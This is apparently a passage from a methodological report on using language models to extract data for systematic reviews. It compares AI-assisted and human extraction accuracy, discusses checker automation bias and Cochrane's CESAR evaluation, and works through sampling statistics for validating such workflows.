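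Checking takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the process gets faster. The most efficient workflow that *meta-pipe* cites took 61 person-hours, and 40 hours of checking would be about two-thirds of that. If the same check were added to AutoSynthesis, which finished in half an hour, it would account for almost all of the time. People who want continuously updated reviews on thousands of subjects may therefore not find enough people to do the checking.

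When a review would otherwise not be updated at all, an unchecked automated result could be useful as an alert. If it differs sharply from the published estimate, a team can check the new studies and update the review properly. A wrong alert wastes some of the team's time, which is less serious than the harm a wrong guideline could do to patients. This use also suits what the systems do best, since otto-SR was better at finding eligible studies than the people it was compared with. However, an extraction error could hide a real change and leave the old review in place.

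Taherinezhad and colleagues also consider updating reviews an especially promising use. When experts have already set the question, selection criteria and outcomes, a system has fewer choices to make than AutoSynthesis had when it started from a single sentence.

### When one model does many reviews

Other objections to full automation would remain even if each automated review were as accurate as a human one.

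**The authors cannot vouch for the data.** Cochrane and its partner organisations hold authors responsible for the finished review. In a fully automated review, the authors can accept blame for a wrong number but have no first-hand reason to believe that the numbers are right. Researchers already rely on statistical software without checking its arithmetic, but they can do so because the same data and settings give the same answer each time and because others have tested the software on problems with known solutions. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its provider can replace it without warning.

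The developers of these systems mostly do not recommend full automation. Xie and colleagues want researchers to verify MetaRigor's output independently, and Taherinezhad and colleagues do not regard AutoSynthesis as a replacement for expert reviewers. A team that ran these systems unchecked would be going against the developers' advice, although their caution doesn't prove that the systems are unsafe.

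**One model can repeat the same error across many reviews.** Mistakes will differ among 100 teams reviewing 100 treatments by hand, but if they all use one system that always takes the last time point, all their reviews will contain that error. Two reviews of the same treatment will also agree with each other, and a guideline panel could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

An error shared by 100 automated reviews is easier to fix than separate errors in 100 human reviews. Once a developer discovers the shared error, one change to the prompt could correct all the automated reviews, and rerunning them might cost a few dollars each. People would have to correct the human reviews one at a time. This advantage depends on someone discovering the error by comparing the data with the papers. It also requires a record of the model, prompt and extracted values behind each review,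 which AutoSynthesis keeps.

**People can produce cheap reviews faster than anyone can check them.** At $1.50 a run, a researcher could try 20 versions of a question for $30 and publish the one with the most interesting answer. If each run had an independent 5% chance of a falsely significant result, there would be a 64% chance of getting at least one. The real figure would be lower because the runs would share many of the same studies, but researchers could still be tempted to pick the most interesting result. Registering the protocol in advance makes this harder, but only if readers compare the finished review with it.

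Supporters can answer that people also publish many poor reviews, and that software could apply good methods more consistently. AutoSynthesis routinely tests for publication bias and rates the quality of each study, which some human teams neglect. But buyers often have little evidence for judging such software. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), an analysis of how researchers report automated review methods, found that 32.5% of papers about software products contained no evaluation, compared with 12.3% of papers about language-model methods. It also found that researchers often call a workflow promising while reporting that it is not yet reliable enough for its intended use.

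## AI extraction with a human checker in working reviews

A model can fill in the table and a person can check it against the papers, which is less ambitious than full automation. The best evidence on this approach comes from a study within a review (SWAR), in which researchers test a method during an ongoing review.

Researchers running a retrospective test can adjust their prompts against a finished table, but in a working review nobody has extracted the data yet. The reviewers also have to use whatever papers their search found, and they need the data for their own analysis by a deadline.

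Gartlehner's group first tested an early version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on ten open-access drug trials from a finished review. Without any human check, it got 96.3% of 160 values right. In the group's later test on working reviews, Claude and a human checker together got 91.0% right. The first test was easier, so the checkers are unlikely to have made the data worse. Its trials were well reported, its 16 fields were carefully defined, data scientists helped, and only three of the 160 values were missing from the papers.

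### Claude and one checker in six reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews. One team worked the traditional way, with one person extracting the data and another checking them. In the other team, Claude extracted data from the same papers and one person checked its output. The study used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between late 2023 and mid-2024.

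The reviews covered topics ranging from nerve blocks after chest surgery to care for bereaved people, and included 63 studies, some of them not randomised. The teams extracted 9,341 values, about 148 per study. A review of counselling to prevent heart disease supplied 35% of the values from only seven studies, so it strongly influences the averages.

Adjudicators compared the two tables without knowing which team had produced which value. According to Gartlehner, one adjudicator read the paper wherever the teams differed, decided who was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second reviewed every discrepancy, and a third settled any disagreements between the first two.

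| | Claude and a checker | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 91.0% (90.4 to 91.6) | 89.0% (88.3 to 89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors (95% interval) | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |
| Missed values | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Values in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated values | 0.8% | 0.5% |
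| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The breakdown by type of error and the two times come from Gartlehner's slides of March 2025.

The intervals understate the uncertainty in the two-percentage-point lead in accuracy. They are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 values were independent, but values from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. The two teams also had different members, so one may have been more careful. Error rates differed more between reviews than between methods. In Gartlehner's interim results, the team with Claude got 5.5% of values wrong in one review and 13.6% in another, while the human team got 6.5% and 15.4%. In the second review, the team with Claude made slightly more major errors (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

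The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a model "can improve accuracy". The published paper calls the method only a potentially viable and more efficient alternative, a claim the data support better.

Major errors, those that could lead to a wrong conclusion, were about equally common in both teams. Claude and the checkers left about 234 in 9,341 values (2.5%), or nearly four per study, and the two-person teams left about 252. The published rates don't separate outcome data from descriptive fields, so it's unclear how many of these errors would have entered a meta-analysis.

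Both accuracy figures are probably too high, because the teams agreed on 77.2% of values and any mistake they shared counted as correct. They differed on the other 22.8%, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so they differed on at least 2.8% of values without either team being wrong. Gartlehner gives the example of one team extracting intention-to-treat results and the other per-protocol results because the instructions were vague.

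The positive predictive values also look too high. Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values made up 3.3% of all items for Claude and its checkers, so 99.2% can't be the share of entered values that were correct. The scoring probably explains this. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the June 2026 protocol for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, counts a wrongly extracted value as a false negative, which lowers sensitivity but not positive predictive value. If Gartlehner's team did the same, about 95% of the entered values were correct.

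All three versions of Claude are now several generations old. The study also pooled their results, so 91.0% is not the accuracy of any one model. A current model would probably give the checker a better draft and raise their combined accuracy. Newer models don't change the error rate for two people working without AI.

### How much the checker contributed

Gartlehner and colleagues tested a model together with a checker, so their results are not evidence for leaving the checker out. That would require the accuracy of Claude's output before anyone checked it, which neither the study's abstract nor Gartlehner's slides give. The final error rate doesn't reveal it either. If checkers add no errors of their own:

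errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share of errors the checker catches)

The 9.0% error rate that remained after checking could come from a draft with 10% errors and a checker who caught one in ten of them, in which case dropping the checker would barely matter. It could equally come from a draft with 30% errors and a checker who caught 70% of them, in which case dropping the checker would more than triple the error rate.

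*Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (2025) reports the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Moonshot-v1-128k, a Chinese model, on 107 trials of complementary medicine. Each model was at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If the figures were exactly 95% and 97%, human help would have removed 40% of the errors. Because both figures are minimums, the real share could be higher or lower.

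Some unchecked drafts have been much worse. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) describes a prospective test in a new review of whether vaccinating adults against pneumococcal disease is worth the cost. A platform built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, extracted the data without human intervention, and a reviewer then checked its output against 21 of the papers. The platform rarely left a field blank when the paper had the answer (98% sensitivity), but about one in seven of its entries was wrong (86% positive predictive value). It had particular trouble with tables.

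In another case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), average accuracy was 72.9%, and every paper's extraction contained at least one error. Wrong values were most common in the cost field, at 25.4%.

Reviewers who use newer models also report many changes. *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, a review of research on children with long-term illnesses, used GPT-5 in Microsoft's Copilot to extract data, which two people then checked in turn. They amended the data from 43 of the 76 publications (57%). The team calls the changes minor. Most made descriptions consistent across studies or added figures that the papers had not reported directly. The review had no separate answer key, so the count leaves out any errors the checkers missed.

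### Why people accept wrong values

A checker may accept a plausible number because a computer supplied it, instead of looking for other information. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives examples from other areas of healthcare. In one study, radiologists misread mammograms when they were shown wrong categories that they believed came from an AI program. In another, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

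These studies show that trained people defer to machines, but they may defer more or less in data extraction. A doctor reading a scan has to make a judgement under pressure, whereas a reviewer can usually open the paper and find the number. But the reviewer also has to check that it is the right kind of number, which the 0.7 in the sleep trial was not.

The fabricated values in the six-review study are the most direct sign of the problem in extraction. About 75 remained after a person had checked Claude's output, compared with about 47 in the tables that two people produced. Fabricated values should be among the easiest errors to catch, because nothing in the paper supports them. The difference is small and could be due to chance or to how the adjudicators classified errors, but the values that remained show that a human check can't be relied on to remove every fabrication.

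In a proper experiment, researchers would plant known errors in a table, tell some checkers that a model had produced it and others that a colleague had, and count the errors each group caught. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for data extraction. Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted errors in a table, but they asked a model rather than human checkers to find them.

Better models could make checkers less attentive, because someone who confirms dozens of correct values in a row may start to skim. Suppose a checker catches 60% of the errors in a draft where 20% of values are wrong, leaving 8% wrong. With a better model that gets 5% wrong, the same catch rate would leave 2%, but a checker who relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors would leave 4%. The table would still be more accurate than before, but the check would remove one percentage point of error instead of 12. A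 team therefore can't assume that its checkers will catch the same share of errors with a new model as they did with an old one.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A reviewer can check in seconds that 52 people in the course group completed the questionnaire, by looking at one box in the flow diagram. Checking that the paper doesn't report serious adverse events can take many minutes, because the reviewer has to search the whole paper and perhaps a supplement and a trial registry. This search also feels like wasted effort, because most of the time the model will be right and the reviewer will find nothing.

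After people had checked Claude's output, 61% of the remaining errors were missed values. The share was 59% in the tables that two people produced, so checkers seem to have trouble with omissions whether Claude or a person extracts the data. A checker may well miss a result that they would also have missed as an extractor.

In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared their own system, TrialMind, with a simpler arrangement in which GPT-4 pulled the relevant passages from papers and people converted them into numbers for a meta-analysis. GPT-4 often failed to find the right passage, and the people could not correct this because they were working from its output rather than searching the papers again. A checker who reads only the cells the model has filled in faces much the same problem.

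The GPT-4 Turbo platform in the vaccine review had the opposite weakness, leaving few blanks but making many wrong entries. Checking its output would mostly mean comparing entries with the paper, which people find easier, but each missed error would put a wrong number in the analysis instead of leaving a gap. A team therefore needs to know which kind of mistake its model tends to make before deciding how to use its checkers' time. The kind of field matters too. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a case study on hospital infusion pumps, AI and human extraction agreed well on structured fields but less well on complex ones that required interpretation.

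### Whether a link to the source helps

Many extraction tools let the checker click on a value to see the passage it came from. This should make invented numbers easier to catch. Wang and colleagues report that fabricated results in TrialMind were easy to spot because they came without a reference. The checker can also notice when a passage describes the wrong outcome, such as a complete response to cancer treatment when the review wanted any response.

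In the TrialMind user study, two participants each extracted data from five papers by hand and checked TrialMind's drafts for another five. Accuracy was 23.5% higher with the drafts, and the work took 63.4% less time. With only two participants, the result could easily reflect their habits or the papers they were given. The study also didn't compare drafts with and without links, so we can't tell what the links contributed.

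The 2019 trial of extraction methods is the best test of links on their own. Linking each entry to its place in the paper saved time but did not make the data more accurate. People made both the entries and the links without AI, and links might help more with a model's errors, particularly fabricated ones.

A link to the source doesn't help the checker when the AI has left a cell blank. It can also make a wrong value more convincing, because a checker who sees the six-month score highlighted in the results table has little reason to look at the neighbouring column. Linking to the whole table instead of a single highlighted cell would probably reduce this risk, but it would save the checker less time.

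### Letting the person go first

Reviewers can avoid being influenced by a model's answers by finishing their own extraction before seeing them. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and only then compared their table with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method takes more work than double extraction alone.

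Helms Andersen and colleagues propose a cheaper version in which a model replaces one of the two people. The person and the model extract data separately, and someone resolves the differences. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted.

This arrangement catches omissions better than checking a draft does. When the person misses a result and the model finds it, the disagreement is visible and someone will look at the paper. Omissions and mistakes common to both would still go unnoticed, as they would with two human extractors.

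A person still has to extract the data from every paper in full. Teams that would otherwise use two human extractors could save one person's work, but a team that hoped only to check an AI draft would save nothing.

### How much time checking saves

Published time savings range from a third to more than four-fifths.

| Test | Without AI, per paper | AI draft with human work, per paper | Time saved |
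|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet | 125 minutes | 84 minutes | 33% |
| *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Moonshot-v1-128k | 86.9 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 83% |
| Kasireddy and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 240 minutes | 64.5 minutes | 73% |
| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, custom GPT | About 36 minutes | Under 14 minutes | About 60% |

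The six working reviews had the smallest average time saving, and the results varied widely between them. According to Gartlehner, the median time fell from 184 to 106 minutes in the heart disease review but rose from 60 to 85 minutes in the nerve-block review. The team also had trouble tracking time consistently, so the figures for single reviews, some with only seven or eight papers, are rough.

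Human work takes up nearly all the remaining time, so a faster model would make almost no difference to the total in either of these studies. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the model's part of the work took 26.6 seconds per study. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, by Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, the model took 4.5 minutes per paper and the human check took the other 60 minutes.

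*Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* tested ExaCT, an older tool that is not a language model, on 75 trials. Reviewers took a median of 8.0 minutes to verify a colleague's extraction but 13.8 minutes to check and amend the software's. Extracting a trial by hand took 16.4 minutes, so the tool saved a lone extractor less than three minutes per trial. It saved much more when it replaced the first of two people, because the team then needed only one person per trial.

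Short checking times can also mean superficial checks. Kasireddy and colleagues report that their model extracted 117,889 data points. If all of these came from the 20 test papers, that is almost 5,900 per paper, and a person would have had to check 98 a minute to finish in an hour. Extracting that many by hand in four hours would also have been impossible, so many were probably blanks or repeated entries. A checker can save time by approving everything, so time savings mean little unless the same study measures how many errors remain after checking.

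For a review with 20 studies, saving 41 minutes per study comes to about 14 hours. That is welcome because extraction is tedious, but it is only a little over 1% of the 1,100 person-hours that *meta-pipe* cites for a traditional review.

### Trials under way

The six-review study did not compare Claude with independent double extraction, Cochrane's standard for outcome data. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial that will make this comparison. The team will randomly assign participants either to check an AI's extraction alone or to do human double extraction. The second group will have twice as many people, presumably because each extraction there needs two.

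The participants will extract event counts and group sizes from ten randomised trials, chosen from a database on extraction errors in reviews of sleep medicine. The main result will be the percentage of correct extractions. Random assignment should make it less likely that one group has better extractors, which was a weakness of the six-review study. But the study covers only ten papers, and event counts and group sizes are simpler than standard deviations or adjusted effects. The team planned to publish the results in 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

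The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 will use 100 trials in children, with 70 fields per trial. The data come from an unpublished project, so the model should be less able to benefit from memorised answers. When one error causes another, as when an extractor picks the wrong primary outcome and then records its result, the researchers will count only the first. This avoids counting one misreading several times, but makes the error rate lower than the share of wrong cells in the table.

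The researchers also plan to keep the model's output from before the human check, which could finally show how much a checker contributes. But under the current protocol, they will compare that output with the reference standard only where the two finished tables disagree. If the checker corrects a mistake by Claude, the tables will usually agree, so the comparison will leave out the correction. Comparing the unchecked output with the checked table for every value would avoid this with little extra work.

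Gartlehner warned in 2024 that a newer model may replace the one being tested before a study ends, as has happened with every version of Claude in the six reviews. A platform study can add new models while it runs. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Cochrane has begun.

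## What a workflow with human checking would have to show

Cochrane's rules let review authors use a language model if they can demonstrate that it won't make their review less rigorous, but researchers have not agreed how accurate a tool must be to meet that condition. Cochrane therefore needs results from its platform study.

### What the review organisations require

In November 2025, Cochrane adopted a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out duties for anyone who publishes a review with these organisations. Review authors are accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They must be able to demonstrate that AI will not compromise the review's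 rigour or integrity. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which includes extracting numbers from a study, and they should use AI with human oversight. They must also follow the law, including on copyright and data protection.

Much of the rest is advice. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that authors consider who will use the review and how many errors those readers could tolerate, and look for evaluations by people with no stake in the tool. They ask authors to publish prompts and outputs "wherever possible and practical". They leave piloting to the authors' judgement. A team that is unsure about a tool may need to test it on its own review, but a well-justified use in a similar review can be enough.

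The newer guidance, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), is stricter on this point. It is a set of three papers whose aims all four organisations support, and Cochrane dates the current version to March 2026. RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, put data extraction under "requires validation within the review". Under the definition Cochrane reproduces, review authors may use the output if they have tested the tool within the review itself and found it adequate, for example comparable to human performance.

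A separate category, "human verification required", covers tasks such as drafting text, where a person typically has to read the entire output and correct it. A table of death counts might not need a full read, possibly because a team can estimate the error rate for extracted numbers by scoring them against a reference standard, which is much harder to do for prose.

Neither document therefore bans unchecked extraction outright. A team could stop checking every value, but only after the model has passed a test on the review's own papers. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, describes the same choice for all tools based on language models, between having people verify the output and validating the tool in a study within the review. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* interprets the guidance the same way, though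 the company sells an extraction tool and has an interest in the more permissive reading.

The duty of human oversight doesn't close this gap. Flemyng describes it as a conscious, justified decision to use AI, and considers it met when authors have met the other three expectations. A person can oversee a tool in this sense without looking at each value. For Cochrane authors, however, the mandatory standard for outcome data still calls for two people, so they would have to justify departing from that standard as well as using the tool.

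Agencies that assess treatments for public health systems have also been cautious about AI. In a 2024 position statement, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) called for transparency, rigour and human supervision. Canada's Drug Agency takes a similar view, encouraging AI only where it is appropriate and valuable.

The agreement between the position statement and RAISE is weaker evidence of consensus than it may seem. Nine of the 13 people who wrote the position statement also worked on RAISE, and several of them are running Cochrane's platform study.

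### How CESAR compares people and tools

The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR) compares people working alone, people working with an AI tool, and the tool working alone. It covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews. In the human arm, two trained researchers complete each step independently, according to Gartlehner and colleagues. CESAR should therefore provide the comparison with double extraction that the six-review study of Claude lacked.

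Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane shortlisted nine, including otto-SR and Elicit, and then chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. It based the choice on information from the developers, not on use in real reviews. Laser AI's makers don't present it as a fully automated reviewer, so the study's automated arm will test it in a role they don't claim for it. Gartlehner and colleagues also disclose an institutional conflict of interest, because RTI International, one of the lead investigator's employers, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

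The researchers will randomly assign the tools to reviews, but the reviews are a convenience sample. Teams that agree to take part may be keener on AI, or better at using it, than most.

CESAR will measure accuracy, ease of use and the time from starting a task to having verified output. It will also repeat each fully automated task ten times within a single day to measure random variation between runs. These repeats won't show how results change if a provider later replaces the model.

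CESAR grades errors as major, moderate or inconsequential. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but, unlike a major one, does not lead to a wrong conclusion. These grades are hard to assign from one cell alone, because the same mistake can distort one pooled estimate and leave another unchanged.

CESAR should avoid this problem by also measuring how errors affect the meta-analyses and the GRADE certainty ratings. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, describes it as the first study that aims to quantify how errors affect a review's findings. The intercropping researchers have since done something similar for one meta-analysis. CESAR will cover more, but even if no conclusion changed in 15 reviews, the true rate of changed conclusions could still be as high as 18%. Reviews that contain several meta-analyses would narrow this range somewhat.

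In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later in the year. None seem to have appeared by early December.

### Boundaries that human reviewers would fail

CESAR can drop a tool partway through. Each measure has a "futility boundary" for the tool's score and a "non-inferiority margin" for the upper end of the score's 95% confidence interval. Crossing either is enough to drop the tool.

Gartlehner and colleagues, in a presentation to the US National Academies, and Flemyng, in a June 2026 article, give different boundaries for data extraction. The last two columns show how the teams in the six-review study would have done.

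| Stop the tool if | Gartlehner and colleagues | Flemyng | Claude and a checker | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is below | 90% | 92% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| The upper limit for sensitivity is below | 98% | 97% | About 90% | About 87% |
| The share of major errors is above | 3% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| The upper limit for major errors is above | 2.5% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

Both teams would have been below the minimum sensitivity in either account, so CESAR would have stopped using the human reviewers if it had applied its rules to people.

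CESAR's sensitivity boundaries come from what people hope a tool will achieve. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest or experience in the field, who expected data extraction with AI to be about 95% accurate. The survey results don't include a comparable figure for extraction by people alone, and some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant. CESAR set its minimum at a level that three-quarters of users expect a tool to exceed, and its target at a level that only a quarter expect it to exceed. The boundaries for major errors draw on the six-review study instead.

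CESAR's use of the term "non-inferiority margin" is also misleading. In a drug trial, the margin is the largest shortfall from the standard treatment that researchers will accept. CESAR's margins are fixed numbers that don't depend on how its human control group performs, so a tool with 89% sensitivity would be dropped even if people working on the same reviews reached only 86%. CESAR's researchers could instead compare the tool directly with the control group.

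Part of the gap may come from how the studies define sensitivity. The six-review study appears to have counted both wrong and missing values against it. The published accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value suggest that between three-quarters and four-fifths of the cells should have contained a value. If only missing values counted, sensitivity would be roughly 93% for Claude and its checkers and 91% to 92% for two people, so both would clear a minimum of 90%. CESAR's results will be hard to interpret unless its researchers state which definition they used.

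The upper target creates another problem, because collecting more data would make the study more likely to reject a tool that is as sensitive as most users want. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of exactly 95%, which is what survey respondents expected. After 100 values, its interval would run from about 89% to 98.4%, so the tool would stay in the study under the 98% rule. After 200 values, the upper limit would be 97.6%, and the study would drop the tool.

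The rule for major errors is hard to justify as written. CESAR's stated reason for using the upper limit is to drop a tool when even the most optimistic estimate falls short, but the upper limit is the optimistic end of the interval for sensitivity and the pessimistic end for errors. If a tool makes 8 major errors in 500 values (1.6%), the interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%. Taken literally, the rule drops the tool because 3.1% is above the margin, whereas a rule based on the optimistic end, 0.7%, would keep it. The literal version also makes the 3% boundary redundant, since any tool above it would already have failed the stricter test.

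The choice of margin also matters for the six-review study. The lower limits for major errors were 2.2% for the team with Claude and 2.4% for the human team. Both would pass a margin of 2.5% and fail one of 2%.

### Steps in a testable workflow

A review team can't wait until these boundaries are settled, but it can organise its work to find out how many errors the model made, how many the checker caught and whether the errors mattered. The table lists the steps of such a workflow and the basis for each.

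| Step | Rests on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define each target result beforehand | Evidence | Fuller definitions usually improved scores, though only slightly for outcome data |
| Pilot on the review's own papers | Evidence | Prompts that did well on one set of papers often did worse on the next |
| Check every value that enters a meta-analysis | Both | Models get these values wrong and one error can change the result, but nobody has properly measured how many errors a checker catches |
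| Sample the other values | Judgement | The statistics are standard, but the team must decide how many errors it can accept |
| Show the source passage | Evidence for speed, judgement for accuracy | Links saved time in the 2019 trial without reducing errors |
| Search separately for omissions | Both | Most errors left after checking were omissions, but nobody has tested a separate search |
| Record the model version and prompt | Evidence | Elicit's accuracy did not improve, and may have fallen, after an upgrade |
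| Rerun the analysis after corrections | Judgement | It costs little and shows whether the corrections mattered |

Suppose the sleep review includes 20 trials, each with six outcome values for the meta-analysis and 40 other fields. That makes 120 outcome values and 800 other fields.

The team starts by writing down that it wants the final Insomnia Severity Index score at eight weeks, for the course against usual care, with everyone analysed in the group they were assigned to. It also decides what to do if a trial measured people at seven weeks, reported only changes in score or tested two versions of the course. Making these decisions before seeing any results keeps people from choosing the more attractive number later.

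The pilot needs two separate sets of papers. Thomas and Hair explain in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that, under RAISE, evaluators should keep the data used to develop prompts separate from the data used to test them. The team could write its prompts using five trials and test them on ten others, from which two people have extracted the data without seeing the model's answers. If it then changes the prompts, it needs new papers for the next test. Ten trials would supply only 60 outcome values, which can be enough to reveal a bad prompt. But even if all 60 were correct, the team could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 5%, which isn't enough to certify the prompt as good.

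For each outcome value, the checker should find the right table, column and time point before looking at the model's answer. The link to the source should open the whole table, including its headings and footnotes.

The team can also test its checker by planting errors in the draft. If the checker catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%. If the same person also corrects 30 real errors, the draft probably contained about 40, so about ten remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The team also has to keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove any the checker misses.

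Searching for omissions is a separate job that covers only the blank outcome cells. Someone who hasn't seen the model's draft is best placed to do it, because they are less likely to accept "not reported" as an answer.

Flemyng and colleagues already ask authors to report the tool's name, version and date of use, and to describe how they verified its output. A team should also save the model's original answers before anyone edits them.

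The last step is to run the meta-analysis on both the unedited and the corrected data. If the results are the same, checking made no difference to this review's conclusion, though it might in another review. If many teams published both sets of results, they would soon provide the missing evidence on unchecked extraction.

### Which fields need a full check

Researchers tested three models on 58 trials in April 2025 and proposed a different division of labour. They sorted the data into tiers by difficulty and by the harm an error could do.

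| Tier | Data | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Achievable now | Study information, such as location, authors and population | Glance at items the system flags |
| 2. Challenging but automatable | Quality assessment, such as risk of bias | Review the model's draft and its supporting evidence |
| 3. Human judgement essential | Statistical results | Confirm every data point |

The third tier matches the workflow above, and the evidence supports it well, because even the best prompts tested missed about a quarter of the statistical results.

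The first tier is harder to defend. The models found only 72% to 85% of the study information, so a light check is justified only if these errors matter little. Glancing at flagged items is also a poor way to find omissions, the most common error in the same test, because a system is unlikely to flag a detail it missed.

Some study information also matters more than its tier suggests. If reviewers want to know whether the sleep course works better for older people, the average age in each trial becomes part of the analysis, and an error in it can create a false difference or hide a real one. A better rule is to check every value that enters a calculation or decides whether a study belongs in the review. Reviewers can check just a sample of the values that only describe the studies.

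The tiers are also based on models that are now well behind the best. A newer model might do well enough to move a field to another tier, but a team would need to test it first.

### How many values to sample

For the 800 descriptive values in the sleep review, the team first decides how many major errors it can accept. If it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5%, it can draw values at random and check them. When the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n values is:

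(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.025, this falls below 5% at n = 119:

0.975¹¹⁹ = 0.049

So 119 randomly chosen values without a major error would be enough for a limit of 2.5%. The team would need 149 for a limit of 2% and 99 for 3%. These figures assume a very large table. If the table had only 800 values, about 110 would be enough for the 2.5% limit.

The sample must include cells that the model left blank, or it will miss the most common kind of error. Checkers should also extract each value themselves, because someone who only confirms the model's answers will overlook some mistakes. If checkers catch only 80% of major errors, a true rate of 2.5% looks like 2%, and the sample has to grow from 119 to 149.

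Errors within a paper tend to occur together, which reduces the information in each extra value. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of values sampled from each paper, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. With six values per paper and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the team would need about 238 values instead of 119. That would take 40 papers, but the sleep review has only 20. Taking 12 values from each of the 20 papers would still be too few, because the design effect would rise to 3.2.

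If one misunderstanding made every value in a paper wrong, ρ would be 1 and the team would need 119 different papers. A sample of a given size is therefore more informative when it is spread over more papers. In a small review, the team may have to check most of the table to reach the same confidence, so sampling would save little work.

A strict test will also reject many good models. If the true rate of major errors is 1%, the chance of drawing 119 values without one is only 30%. The team can allow for some errors by drawing a larger sample. One major error in 188 values, or two in 250, also supports a rate below 2.5%. With 250 values, a model with a 1% error rate would pass 54% of the time. The team has to choose the sample size in advance, because if it keeps drawing values until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

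A workflow could pass with 19 major errors among the 800 values, a rate just under 2.5%. That may be acceptable in a table describing the trials, but it is too many for data that enter a meta-analysis. At a rate of 2.5%, a table of 30 outcome values has a 53% chance of containing at least one major error, which is why the workflow calls for checking every outcome value.

### When a team could stop checking a field

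The same reasoning suggests that dropping the human check would require evidence about a single field, because an average over many fields can hide poor results in one. The test papers would have to resemble the review's own and not have been used to develop the prompt. Testers would need to count omissions as errors and show that the upper limit of the error rate, not just the estimate, is below a level chosen beforehand.

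The number of people randomised comes close to meeting these conditions. When Courvoisier and colleagues required four of five small models to agree, less than 1% of the typical group's answers were wrong, and the upper limit for that error rate is about 1.6%. Each abstract supplied only one value, so errors could not cluster within papers. A team could reasonably accept such answers for a descriptive table and have a person check the 10% of trials where the models did not agree. But the result wouldn't justify using these numbers in a meta-analysis that needs the number of people measured.

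A few wrong values can badly distort a meta-analysis, so a low error rate is not enough. Testers would also have to run many meta-analyses with and without human checking and find that the conclusions seldom changed. They would need to test whether the errors tend to go in one direction, because such errors don't average out.

RAISE's example of an adequate tool is one that performs about as well as people, but showing this takes a large sample. Suppose human reviewers make major errors in 2.5% of values, and a team wants to show that the model's rate is no more than one percentage point higher. To have the usual 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% test, the team would need about 3,000 values from each method, assuming that the model is in fact as good as the people and that errors are independent. If errors cluster, it would need more. The six-review study was large enough to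 attempt this comparison, but a review of 20 trials with 120 outcome values is too small. Teams doing reviews of that size would have to pool their results, using the same definitions of a field and of a major error.

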